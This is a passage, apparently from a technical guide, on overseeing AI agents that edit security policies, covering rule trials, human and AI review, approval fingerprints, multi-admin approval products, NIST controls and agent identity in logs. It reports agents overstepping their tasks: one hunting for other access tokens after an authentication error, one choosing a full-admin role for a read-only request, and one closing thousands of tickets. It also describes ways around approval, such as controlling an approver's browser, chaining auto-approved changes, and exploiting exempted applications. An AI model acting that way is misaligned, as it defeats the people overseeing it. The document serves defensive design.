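- a spreadsheet with numbers split by spaces or hyphens
- a scanned form
- a text export larger than 10 MB, with the card numbers near the end
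- a file with one card number among many invoice numbers
- a delivery list with long tracking numbers and no cards, which the rule should ignore

By the rule of three, a security rule that catches all 30 seeded files could still miss up to about 10% of similar files, and far more of any kind the administrator didn't think to include. Someone other than the agent that wrote the rule should choose the files, so that the same misreading of the request doesn't affect both the rule and its test.

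Sign-in policies are easier to test by simulation. Microsoft's What If tool shows which policies would apply to a hypothetical sign-in. In an example from Microsoft, a fictional company, Contoso, wants stronger checks on risky sign-ins to its payroll application from outside trusted networks. It saves the policy in report-only mode, then uses the tool to confirm that users would have to sign in again in the right situations.

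Simulation can reveal that a policy is too lax even when the report-only log shows no problems. In the earlier example, the agent applied a request for "only encrypted laptops for payroll" to the payroll department instead of the payroll application. Simulating a sales manager's sign-in to the payroll application would show the administrator that the new policy doesn't apply, without waiting for a real sign-in. The tool also has a programming interface, so a company could keep a list of sign-ins with expected results and run it whenever an agent changes a policy. The list should include sign-ins that must succeed, such as one from an emergency account, as well as those that must fail.

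However, a simulation covers only the cases on its list, so it can miss things people actually do that report-only mode would record. The field engineers with unsuitable tablets, for example, would probably appear in a report-only log before anyone thought to simulate their sign-ins.

Trials also need an end date, because a report-only rule is easy to forget and looks much like an enforced one in a list of rules. Google suggests running its Chrome server's health check on a schedule, with alerts for DLP rules "stuck in audit-only mode". The check also reports inactive rules as critical issues, even though Google's own restriction requires agents to leave blocking rules inactive until a person has reviewed them. An administrator may be tempted to enable such a rule just to clear the warning.

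If the company sets the criteria for promoting a rule before the trial, the decision depends less on how favourably an agent words its summary of the log. For the card-number rule, the company might require that it catch every seeded file and make no more than ten wrong matches a day over 20 working days, counted from when the rule starts running. If the rule hasn't met the criteria by the end date, the administrator can extend the trial, rewrite the condition, or delete the rule and any content the trial saved.

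## Human review and approval

"Approval" can refer to several checks that give very different protection. An administrator may click "Allow" in an AI application, another administrator may approve the change in the security product, or a colleague may review a configuration file before it takes effect.

### Three kinds of approval

Many AI applications show a prompt before they send a tool call, and the person who made the request allows or denies it. This can stop an agent that has misread the request, but nobody else gets a chance to object. The same person can often turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

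Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain that this is partly why Cloudflare didn't rely on prompts in the client. A vendor can also change the default. In an October update to its post, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace the prompts for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An administrator who has connected a security product to one of these apps may see fewer prompts without changing anything.

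A security product can instead hold a change until a different administrator approves it. This works with any client because the product itself enforces the hold.

Companies that keep their policies as text files can also require a colleague to review each edit before it is merged. Software then copies the merged file to the live product.

| Approval | Who decides | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|
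| Prompt in the AI application | The person using the agent | Usually that person, unless the company restricts the setting |
| Second administrator, enforced by the product | Another administrator | Administrators who manage the feature, often only with a colleague's approval |
| Review before merging | A colleague | Usually the repository's administrators; anyone who can edit the live policy can also avoid it |

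### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the exact difference between the old and new settings, the people and devices affected, the results of report-only testing, the original request and a way to undo the change. Without the original request, the reviewer can check whether a rule is valid but not whether anyone asked for it.

In the earlier example of the sales team, an agent could stop most of the false alarms by exempting the customer database, any address containing "crm", or the whole sales group. A poor review request for the change might read:

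> Narrowed the customer-data paste rule to stop false alarms for sales. Cuts warnings by over 97%. Low risk. Please approve.

All three exceptions fit this description, including the one that lets sales staff paste customer records into personal email. A good request for the same change would rule out the two dangerous versions (the details are invented):

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Difference | Old condition: pasted text matches the "Customer records" detector. New condition: the same, unless the site is exactly `crm.example.com`. No other setting changes. |
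| People and devices | The rule covers 1,200 people on managed Chrome browsers. About 140 of them, all in sales, paste into this site. |
| Test results | An audit-only copy with the new condition ran for a week. The old rule matched 400 pastes and the copy matched 10. A test paste of invented records into personal webmail triggered both. |
| Original request | "Stop the warnings for the customer database, but pasting a customer record into personal webmail must still trigger one." |
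| Way back | Restore the old condition, saved as version 12. Allow up to 24 hours for browsers to receive it. |

Ordinary software should fill in the review request with the test results and the difference between the old and new settings, taking both directly from the product. If the agent writes them, a mistake in its understanding of the rule can reappear in the request. Vatsa and colleagues' experiment showed that a model's explanation of a wrong policy can be convincing.

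It is less clear whether the reviewer should also read the agent's reasoning. *Zero Trust for Agentic Pipelines That Touch Cloud Production* (Patel, 2026) recommends that agents store the logic behind every action and that reviewers treat unclear logic as a sign of high risk. Anthropic, by contrast, doesn't show the agent's messages to the AI reviewer in Claude Code, because a persuasive justification could lead it to a bad decision (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). A human reviewer could reasonably examine the change and form a view before reading the agent's explanation.

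Microsoft's policy agent for Entra has a preview feature that lets it open a change request in ServiceNow, a system for tracking IT work. Microsoft says the request includes the type of policy, the users or groups affected and the agent's rationale, and that the agent can make the change automatically once someone approves it. Microsoft doesn't mention whether reviewers also see the exact difference between the old and new settings or any test results, so a company that uses the feature should check.

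### Binding approval to the exact change

Suppose a reviewer approves the exception for the customer database at 10:00. At 10:30 a colleague adds passport numbers to the same rule. At 11:00 the agent saves its full copy of the rule, which contains the approved exception but not the passport numbers. This overwrites the colleague's change, so the company loses a protection that no reviewer agreed to remove, even though nobody tampered with the proposal.

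To prevent this, the product can attach the approval to a fingerprint, a short value that software calculates from the settings with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. Even a one-character change to the settings produces a different fingerprint. If *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint is:

*F* = *H*(target, current settings, proposed settings)

The process has four steps:

1. Software writes out the target and both versions of the settings in a fixed order and calculates *F*.
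2. The reviewer sees those same settings and approves *F*, with an expiry time.
3. When the agent submits the change, the product reads the live settings and calculates the fingerprint again.
4. If the two values match, the product saves the change and marks the approval as used. Otherwise it refuses, and the change needs a new review.

In the example, the colleague's edit changes the current settings, so the product rejects the agent's change at 11:00. It would also reject the change if the agent had swapped in the exception for the whole sales group. The product has to compare the settings and save the change as a single operation, or someone could save another edit between the two steps.

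The fingerprint covers only the data used to calculate it. A DLP rule refers to its detector by name, so someone could rewrite the detector's pattern after the approval without changing the rule's settings. The fingerprint should therefore include the detector's contents. Group membership is harder to cover because it may change daily for ordinary reasons. One option is to include the group's identifier and ask for a new review only if the number of members has changed substantially.

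### Products that enforce a second approver

Microsoft Intune, which manages companies' computers and phones, has a feature called Multi Admin Approval. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* lists what the feature can protect, including device compliance policies, configuration policies, scripts, administrator roles and commands to wipe a device. Conditional access policies aren't on the list. But many conditional access policies require a compliant device, so an agent that weakens a compliance policy could admit devices that the company meant to keep out.

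In Intune, an administrator who changes a protected setting has to enter a business justification. A member of the approver group then accepts or rejects the request. If it is accepted, the requester selects "Complete" to apply the change. Nobody can approve their own request, not even a Global Administrator. Requests expire if nobody processes them within three days, and Intune doesn't notify approvers, so the requester has to contact one if the change is urgent.

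Reinhard (2026) explains in *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls* that before June 2026, Intune required approval for changes to protected settings only when a signed-in administrator made them. A script or agent using an application's own credential could make the same changes without approval.

Intune now also holds changes submitted by applications until a person approves them. In the sequence Microsoft documents, the application submits the change with a justification, and Intune returns a 403 error and an approval code. After a person approves the request in the admin centre, the application resends the original request with the code. An application can't approve a request, but an agent that controls an approver's signed-in browser might be able to, because Intune would probably detect only the approver's account.

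The 403 error could also mislead an agent, because it normally means that the caller lacks permission. In one incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching for other access tokens. An MCP server for Intune should therefore translate the error into something like "waiting for approval".

Companies can exclude an application from the check if a second administrator agrees. Reinhard considers this the more realistic option for fully unattended automation, but warns that every excluded application is a bypass. An agent running under an excluded application could change the protected settings without review.

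Microsoft doesn't specify whether Intune compares the resubmitted request with the approved one. A company can find out by getting a harmless test script approved and resubmitting it with one line changed. It should also test whether one administrator can delete an approval policy. Microsoft lists these policies as protected, but its instructions for resolving a deadlock over roles involve deleting an approval policy and don't mention a second approval.

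NetApp, a data-storage company, offers a similar feature in its ONTAP software. NetApp's *Learn about ONTAP multi-admin verification* lists commands for which a customer can require approval, such as deleting backup snapshots, changing audit settings and disabling ransomware protection. Changes to the verification rules also need approval. However, a customer can ask NetApp Support to turn off the feature without an approver's consent, so an attacker might try to impersonate an administrator to the support desk.

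Software can create these requests too. An example request in NetApp's *Manage multi-admin-verify approval requests* specifies the command `volume delete`, the volume, the two users who may run the command and the number of approvals required. The command and its target fully describe a deletion, but a modification also depends on the new values, and the documented request has no separate field for them. A company should test whether an approval to modify something restricts the change to specific values.

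NetApp also applies its rules to the current state of the system rather than to the result of the change. If a rule protects volumes of 5 GB, shrinking one to 2 GB needs approval, but enlarging a 2 GB volume to 5 GB doesn't. The same design would be dangerous for access policies. If only policies that already cover the finance servers needed approval, an agent could add those servers to a different policy without approval.

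*Trust, but verify*, a NetApp marketing post by Dunbar, recommends multi-admin verification to guard against destructive operations by AI agents. But NetApp's documentation warns that the feature isn't intended for heavy automation, because every protected task would have to wait for a person to approve it. The documentation suggests applying the rules only to volumes without automation, which would exclude the volumes that an agent manages. The feature is much better suited to an agent that often creates volumes but rarely deletes them than to one that deletes them hourly.

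NetBackup, a backup product from Cohesity, removes one opportunity to substitute a different change for the approved one. According to Cohesity's *Workflow to configure multi-person authorization for NetBackup operations*, an operation runs once an approver accepts its ticket, so in most cases the requester doesn't submit it again. API keys are an exception. Cohesity's *NetBackup operations that need multiperson authorization* lists adding exempted users among the operations that need approval, so administrators can't exempt themselves on their own.

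### What NIST requires

SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, includes a control on configuration changes called CM-3. It requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, then review each proposed change, explicitly considering the effects on security and privacy, and approve or reject it. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, the organisation must also document its decisions, implement the approved changes, keep records and monitor the process. STIGViewer's *Configuration Change Control* lists CM-3 for the moderate and high baselines, the sets of controls for systems where a failure would do more harm.

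CM-3 has no exemption for changes made by software. NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, says it covers changes to configuration settings and unscheduled or unauthorised changes. An organisation that controls changes to DLP rules would therefore also have to review the rules an agent writes.

NIST's control AC-5 covers separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes a sensitive change may not also approve it. It requires an organisation to identify which duties of "individuals" need separating and to set access permissions accordingly. NIST says the aim is to reduce the risk that someone abuses their privileges without an accomplice. The organisation chooses which duties to separate, so AC-5 doesn't by itself require two people for every policy change.

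If an organisation requires two parties, an agent and its own user should count as one. Otherwise, a dishonest administrator could choose the request, repeat it until the agent produces the desired change, and approve the result, all without an accomplice. The catalogue's wording supports this reading, because its control on least privilege refers to "processes acting on behalf of users", while AC-5 refers to individuals.

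*CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces NIST's text on dual authorisation, a stricter, optional requirement under which two qualified individuals must approve and implement a change, and both are accountable for it. An agent can't be accountable in that sense. Giving it a separate account would make the log look as though two people were involved when there was only one.

If Alice's agent proposes a change and Bob reviews it, Alice and Bob count as two parties. If Bob lets his agent approve it, the credentials still belong to two people, but only Alice has made a decision. NIST may address such cases more directly in future, since it is developing versions of its controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

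### How well people review

Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its August 2026 post put the figure at 97%. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cited the 93% figure as a sign that human oversight isn't working as designed. An acceptance rate alone can't establish this, because a careful reviewer would also accept 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't accept everything. But some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a danger the user noticed.

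A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command they were shown. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved, but missed six that the testers rejected. Combining the two would have stopped 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer stopped alone.

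Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than administrators working on their own company's systems. The prompts also interrupted another task, whereas an administrator opens a change request in order to review it. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what share of faulty access policies a second administrator would catch. The decline over a session is probably more relevant, because people who review changes all day can also get into the habit of accepting them.

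The study is less informative about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily. All the testers worked with an AI agent, so the results don't show whether they would have checked a colleague's commands more carefully.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. People chose which mode to use, so differences in the work done in each mode may explain part of the gap.

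### Two hundred proposals a day

Even good reviewers let some faults through when there are many proposals. Suppose agents propose 200 changes a day, 2% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 75% of the faulty ones. There are four faulty changes, the reviewers catch three, and the company enforces one every day. Over 250 working days, that is 250 faulty settings. (These figures are invented.)

If *N* is the number of proposals, *f* the share that are faulty and *c* the share of faults that reviewers catch, then:

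Faulty changes enforced = *N* × *f* × (1 − *c*)

| Situation | Faulty changes enforced a day |
|---|---|
| The original case | 1 |
| Tests remove half the faulty proposals before review | 0.5 |
| Another reviewer independently catches 75% of what remains | 0.25 |
| Reviewers catch only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study | About 3.5 |

The third row is optimistic, because two reviewers reading the same misleading summary will tend to miss the same fault. A single reviewer working eight hours would have only 2.4 minutes for each proposal, so a catch rate of 75% may not last. A company can measure its own catch rate as Anthropic did, by occasionally adding a faulty proposal that can't take effect and recording whether the reviewer rejects it.

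Patel recommends single-click approval to prevent bottlenecks, with each approval tied to a named person. Approving with one click would save time but wouldn't help the reviewer notice a fault. Fewer and clearer requests would probably help more.

### Review by another AI model

The main argument for AI reviewers is that human reviewers get tired. In Anthropic's study, the automated reviewer's performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. It can also check every call, including those made at night. Inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the call because the role was much broader than the request.

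Anthropic's automated reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. A quick filter allows or flags each call, and the model reasons about flagged calls before making a final decision. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real calls from its employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its task.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Administrators' requests are often just as vague.

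Hiding the results of earlier tool calls from the reviewer protects it from instructions planted in them, but also withholds facts it may need. If an agent looks up the payroll department and then creates a rule for the unit `EXAMPLE-UNIT`, the reviewer can't tell whether that identifier belongs to payroll. A reviewer for security settings would need to get the unit's name from a trusted source, such as the directory.

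Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs separately tested Claude models with the reviewer on, and none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed, so most of that resistance came from the models themselves.

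The best argument against replacing a human approver with this kind of AI reviewer is that the AI only checks whether an action matches the user's request. If an administrator asks an agent to open the finance servers to contractors, a policy that does so will pass the check. A second administrator can ask whether contractors should have that access at all, and might know that the finance director refused it last week.

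Anthropic says its automated reviewer is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the automated reviewer for all his coding but switches to manual approval for work that touches other teams. Most security settings affect other teams, so by that standard an AI reviewer should screen proposed changes before a person sees them. It could reject a change but not approve one alone.

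### Approving low-risk changes automatically

A company can also reduce reviewers' workload by allowing some types of change without review. For example, creating a detector that no rule uses yet has no immediate effect on anyone. Skipping review of such changes gives reviewers more time for new access policies and exceptions to DLP rules.

Whether this reduces faults depends on how much better the remaining reviews become. Suppose 160 of the 200 daily proposals are low-risk and 0.5% of those are faulty, while 8% of the other 40 are faulty. There are still four faulty proposals a day. Automatic approval lets through all 0.8 faults in the low-risk class, so reviewers would have to catch about 94% of the other 3.2, up from 75%, to keep the number that get through at one a day. The company might still prefer automatic approval at a lower catch rate, because a fault in an unused detector does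 much less harm than one in an access policy.

Opponents can point to cases where people define the safe class for their own convenience. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% have rules that are practically equivalent, such as one allowing anything run with Python. The share of users with such permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

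Small changes can also combine into a large one. An agent might create an unused detector that matches nothing, get it approved automatically, and later propose replacing a working detector with it. The second request would look routine unless the reviewer opened the new detector. Automatic approval is therefore easiest to defend when the company classifies each change's risk by its contents, reviews a random sample of the automatically approved changes, and stops treating a detector as low-risk as soon as a rule refers to it.

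## Attribution: establishing who made a change

Attribution means establishing which person, agent, session and instruction led to a change. Roe-Meschke and Johnson introduce Cloudflare's WriteGuard with an imagined case in which this is difficult. An engineer called Joe spends an afternoon closing bug tickets by hand. Several background agents are also working under his account in three sessions, and one of them, given a slightly too broad prompt for a cleanup task, closes thousands of tickets. The ticketing system records all the closures under Joe's name, and the network logs don't distinguish one agent session from another.

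A colleague who opens the log might reason as follows:

1. The log shows that Joe's account closed the tickets.
2. Only Joe uses Joe's account.
3. Therefore, Joe closed the tickets.

The argument fails because Joe's agents also use his account. The log shows only that either Joe or a program with his credential closed each ticket. Scripts and shared passwords have always made it doubtful that only the employee uses an account, and this assumption is false by design at a company that lets agents work through employees' accounts.

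The speed of the closures suggests that an agent was involved, but it doesn't show which tickets Joe closed himself. Suppose the agent closed 4,000 and Joe closed 40. Someone who attributes every closure to the agent, and reopens the tickets on that basis, will be right 99% of the time but will also reopen all 40 that Joe had finished. This problem would be worse with access policies. If an administrator corrects some policies while her agent damages others, reverting every change made under her name would also undo her corrections.

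### What attribution has to establish

"Who did it?" combines several questions, and the answers usually come from different places.

| Question | Answer in Joe's case | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Which account? | Joe's | The product's log |
| Which person? | Joe, who ran the agents | The identity system or a register of agents' owners |
| Which AI application? | The one running the cleanup task | Sign-in records or a gateway |
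| Which session? | One of three | The application or a gateway |
| Which model version? | Not part of the story | The application or the model's provider |
| Which instruction? | The cleanup prompt | The application's session history |

During an incident, the session is the most urgent of these to identify because someone has to stop it. The instruction is more useful afterwards, when Joe wants to avoid a repeat. The model version matters if a prompt that worked for months starts causing damage, since the provider may have replaced the model and other people's agents may be making the same mistake.

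These answers don't determine who is responsible. Suppose Joe wrote the cleanup prompt himself and ignored a colleague's warning that it was too broad. Now suppose his manager gave him the prompt and told him to run it. All six answers could be the same in both cases, but most people would blame Joe more in the first. In either case, Cloudflare might also be partly responsible for letting an agent close thousands of tickets without a limit.

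A company can reasonably make employees answerable for everything their agents do, which gives Joe a reason to write careful prompts. But this rule wouldn't have shortened the half hour people spent looking for the faulty session, or helped them find the tickets Joe closed by hand.

### Three identity designs

Suppose Alice, an administrator, asks an agent to let contractors reach a test server. The entry in the product's log depends on which credential the agent uses. The records below are illustrations.

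The agent can use Alice's own credential, as Joe's agents used his:

```json
{"time": "14:02:11", "action": "policy.update",
 "target": "test-server", "account": "alice@example.com"}
```

When the product can't distinguish the agent from Alice, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. Impersonation is probably so common because it needs no changes to the product. But the record is the same as if Alice had made the change herself in the console.

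The agent can instead have its own account:

```json
{"time": "14:02:11", "action": "policy.update",
 "target": "test-server", "account": "policy-agent-07"}
```

A record that names only the agent doesn't show who asked for the change. A register of owners can supply the name if Alice is the agent's only user, but if five administrators use it, the register doesn't show which of them made the request.

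With a delegated token, the agent acts for Alice and the credential names both:

```json
{"time": "14:02:11", "action": "policy.update",
 "target": "test-server", "subject": "alice@example.com",
 "actor": "policy-agent-07"}
```

This is the most informative of the three records, although it still leaves out the session, the model version and the instruction.

### How token exchange names both parties

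OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program obtain limited access to a service without the user's password. The document by Jones and colleagues, also known as RFC 8693, extends it so that a program can trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it in January 2020, well before MCP existed. An agent could use it like this:

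1. Alice signs in, and the agent receives a token that identifies her.
2. The agent sends this token to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens, as the `subject_token`. It also sends a token that identifies itself, as the `actor_token`.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens. Alice's token may include a `may_act` claim, which identifies a party that is allowed to act for her.
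4. The server issues a new token that names Alice and the agent.
5. The agent presents the new token to the security product, which can use both names to decide whether to permit the change and can record them in its log.

The main contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://policies.example.com",
  "scope": "policies.write",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "policy-agent-07" }
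}
```

Each entry is a claim, a statement the issuer makes about the token or the parties. The top-level `sub` claim identifies the subject, Alice. The `act` claim identifies the actor, the agent working on her behalf with her authority.

If the agent sends only Alice's token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if it sends both, the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both. So a vendor's statement that its product "supports token exchange" doesn't establish that the agent's name will appear anywhere. The product also has to copy the `act` claim into its log, because if the log keeps only the subject, it will again look as though Alice acted alone.

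### Agent-identity standards in late 2026

RFC 8693 provides a way to name an agent, but standards developers haven't settled on a single way to use it. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't represent delegated actors consistently across token types and don't classify what kind of entity an actor is.

The most advanced proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), identifies the user in the token's `sub` claim and the agent in `client_id`, which normally names the application that requested the token. This works with ordinary OAuth sign-in, without a token exchange. But a log search that looks for agents only in `act` would miss every agent identified this way.

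Six people from companies including OpenAI, AWS, Okta and Zscaler wrote that draft. An IETF working group on workload identity (how running programs identify themselves) has since adopted it. The group's own document, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, replaced Kasselman and colleagues' version in September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change substantially before it becomes a standard.

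Several other drafts cover parts of the same problem:

- WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, describes a proposal from August 2025 that would show the agent's name on the consent screen. The resulting token would identify the user, the client and the agent.
- Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation through several agents.
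- Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, relies on existing mechanisms and defines no new claims.

Kasselman and colleagues also write in their draft that a click on "Allow" in an AI application isn't enough by itself to prove a person's consent, and that the application should turn the click into a grant from the authorization server. This would help with attribution because evidence of consent would also exist outside the application whose agent is under investigation.

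The draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the agent, the person it acts for, the action, the decision to permit or refuse it, and an identifier that links related requests. It doesn't include the model version or the instruction. A company could record every field on the list and still be unable to explain why Joe's agent closed the tickets.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) to request comments on a possible project. One question is whether the metadata in an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. For Joe, a fixed identity would put all three sessions under one name. A new identity for each task would separate them, but would make it harder to find everything one agent has done over a year. A stable agent identifier with a separate session identifier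 would avoid both problems.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's listing for a conference session on the feedback. NIST has published a summary of the responses and now accepts comments continuously, but it has not yet produced a draft project description. The project's current page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".

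### Should an agent have its own identity?

Cloudflare keeps the employee's identity and adds details of the MCP client and session. It rejected separate accounts for agents because they would add permissions to manage and obscure who was responsible.

WriteGuard also sends a central log an event that records the server, tool, risk tier, outcome, user, client and duration. Roe-Meschke and Johnson don't list the session among these fields, though they write elsewhere that WriteGuard adds it. A company trying the product should check that the log can be searched by session, because the user and client alone might not separate Joe's three sessions.

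This approach works with applications that have no built-in support for agents, and the agent's permissions can't exceed Joe's. But if Joe's agent uses his token to call the ticketing system directly, the only record is in the ticketing system's own log, which attributes the action to Joe.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, argues that an agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it. When people share their own credentials with an agent, the company loses non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone took an action so that they can't credibly deny it.

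Joe can't prove from the log that an agent closed the tickets, even though one did. A colleague who deliberately deletes an access policy could falsely blame an agent, and nobody could disprove the claim from the log. If agents had separate credentials, it would be much harder to blame one for a deletion made from the colleague's own account, provided that the agent had no access to that account.

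Cloudflare objects to agent accounts that stand alone, while Fisher and Galluzzo want agent identities bound to a user. A delegated token could satisfy both, since it names the agent and the product can still refuse anything that Alice herself couldn't do. However, many products recognise only a user. Delegated tokens are therefore the better choice where a product can read and log them, and Cloudflare's method is a sensible substitute elsewhere.

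### Microsoft's agent gets its own identity

Microsoft has changed the design of its Conditional Access Optimization Agent. In December 2025, Microsoft's *How to review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access optimization agent* still listed as a limitation that the agent ran as the user who enabled it.

By June 2026, the agent could have its own identity in Microsoft Entra. New installations use this identity by default. Existing ones can keep running as a user until an administrator selects "Create agent identity", after which the company can't switch back. Two companies using the same agent may therefore have quite different logs.

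Microsoft's explanation of those logs is slightly confusing because it associates the agent's actions with "the user or agent identity who enabled the agent", although an agent identity presumably runs the agent instead of enabling it. The name of the account is in the agent's settings. A company that switches from an administrator's account to an agent identity should note the date, because earlier entries will show the administrator and later ones will show the agent, so a search for either name would find only part of the agent's history.

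The agent's own identity doesn't show who approved a suggestion, but in one case Microsoft provides other evidence. When a person approves a suggestion to add users to a policy, the agent puts those users in a new group and the approver becomes an owner of the group. This evidence is useful but weak, because administrators can change the group's owners later.

### What product logs contain

AWS keeps unusually detailed records for its own MCP servers. CloudTrail, its activity log, records calls to the AWS MCP Server as `AwsMcpEvent` events. AWS's sample entry includes the caller's identity, a session identifier and an exact copy of the tool call's parameters. An investigator can therefore see what the agent asked AWS to do, but not the instructions the person gave the agent.

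The sample entry uses a 2024 version of MCP. The July 2026 revision removed the protocol's own session identifier, so companies should check that CloudTrail still fills in this field for newer clients. AWS also records OAuth sign-ins with the client's identifier and a reference to the sign-in session, and later calls repeat that reference. This links a call to a sign-in, but one sign-in could cover several agent sessions.

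When an agent uses one of these servers to change a setting in another AWS service, the server adds two values to the request. According to AWS, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for any call through an AWS-managed MCP server, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` identifies the server. Customers can also use these values in access policies, for example to let Alice delete a storage bucket directly but not through an MCP server.

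The values show that a call went through the MCP server, although AWS presents them as a way to distinguish AI-driven actions from human ones. If an agent runs an AWS command in Alice's terminal, the call doesn't go through that server and so lacks the values. Pico, a developer, adds in the blog post *AWS marked the agent traffic* that the values disappear if the call passes through Lambda, the AWS service that runs code on demand. This is one developer's claim, but it is plausible because a Lambda function normally makes its own calls with its own role. A company can check it by having an agent trigger a harmless function and reading the log.

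Microsoft Entra's audit log has a property called `agentType`, which can appear with the party that initiated an action, the party that performed it and the object it affected. Microsoft logs an agent identity's activity as service principal events, the category for software accounts. But some agents have a user account, and their activity appears as user events. A search of only service principal events would miss these agents, and a search of user events would mix them with people unless it also checked `agentType`.

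Sign-in logs have a similar problem. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that companies' existing alerts and filters don't recognise the new `agentType` values. The `agentType` property also probably depends on the agent having an identity in Entra. If so, an MCP server that signs in as Alice would produce an ordinary user event.

Google Workspace and Okta have general-purpose log fields that predate AI agents. The table gives their long-established fields alongside those of AWS and Entra.

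| Log | Account | Agent or application | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | `userIdentity` | `AwsMcpEvent`; OAuth client ID in sign-in events | `mcpEventDetails.sessionId`; sign-in session reference |
| Microsoft Entra audit log | `initiatedBy`, `performedBy` | `agentType` | `correlationId` links related events, not a whole agent session |
| Google Workspace admin log | `actor.email`, `actor.callerType` | Client ID and application name, in a separate OAuth log | No general field for an agent session |
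| Okta System Log | `actor` | `client.userAgent` | `authenticationContext.externalSessionId`, for the sign-in session |

Google's Chrome MCP server obtains the OAuth token itself, so an OAuth record may identify that server but not the AI application connected to it. With Okta's server, the logged actor should be a person if someone signed in, or an application if the server used a cryptographic key. An administrator can quickly check what either log shows by having an agent create a test detector or group and then reading the entry.

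### Which identifiers are verified?

Some of these values come from a system that has checked them, while others are whatever the client sent. The difference matters most when someone has a reason to lie, but an unchecked value can also mislead people after an honest mistake, such as two applications using the same name.

| Identifier | Who supplies it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The product, from the credential | The caller had a valid credential for the account |
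| `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` | AWS's MCP server | The call came through an AWS-managed server |
| `agentType` | Entra | Entra recognises the account as an agent's |
| OAuth client ID | The client, with a check by the authorization server | Which application obtained the token, if it had to prove its identity with a key or certificate |
| MCP client name, user agent | The client | Only what the client calls itself |
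| Session identifier | The client, gateway or server | Which calls belong together, if a trusted gateway or server issued it |
| Model version, instruction | The AI application | What the application reported |

Verifying which account made a change doesn't prove who was using the account. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that anyone who obtains an API key or an ordinary access token can use it. They recommend short-lived tokens and methods that require the caller to prove it holds a matching cryptographic key, so that a copied token is useless without the key.

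Kasselman and colleagues also insist that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because planted text could trick the model into revealing them. That would damage attribution too, since whoever received the credentials could make changes under the agent's name.

### The owner has left

Alice sets up an agent that reviews access policies every night, then leaves the company in March. In June the agent removes a group from a policy.

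If the agent runs on Alice's credential, it should stop working when the company disables her account. This is good for security but may also stop a check that her colleagues rely on. Microsoft describes a milder case, in which its policy agent fails because the temporary administrator rights of the person who enabled it have expired.

But disabling Alice's account may not stop the agent immediately. Jones and colleagues explain that a token exchange doesn't closely link the old token to the new one. Whether revoking the first also revokes the second depends on the implementation. An agent that works without a user present may also have a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens after the original credential has expired. The log could then show Alice changing policies three months after she left. Those entries would suggest that her agent's access wasn't revoked, but they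 would be very weak evidence that Alice made the changes herself.

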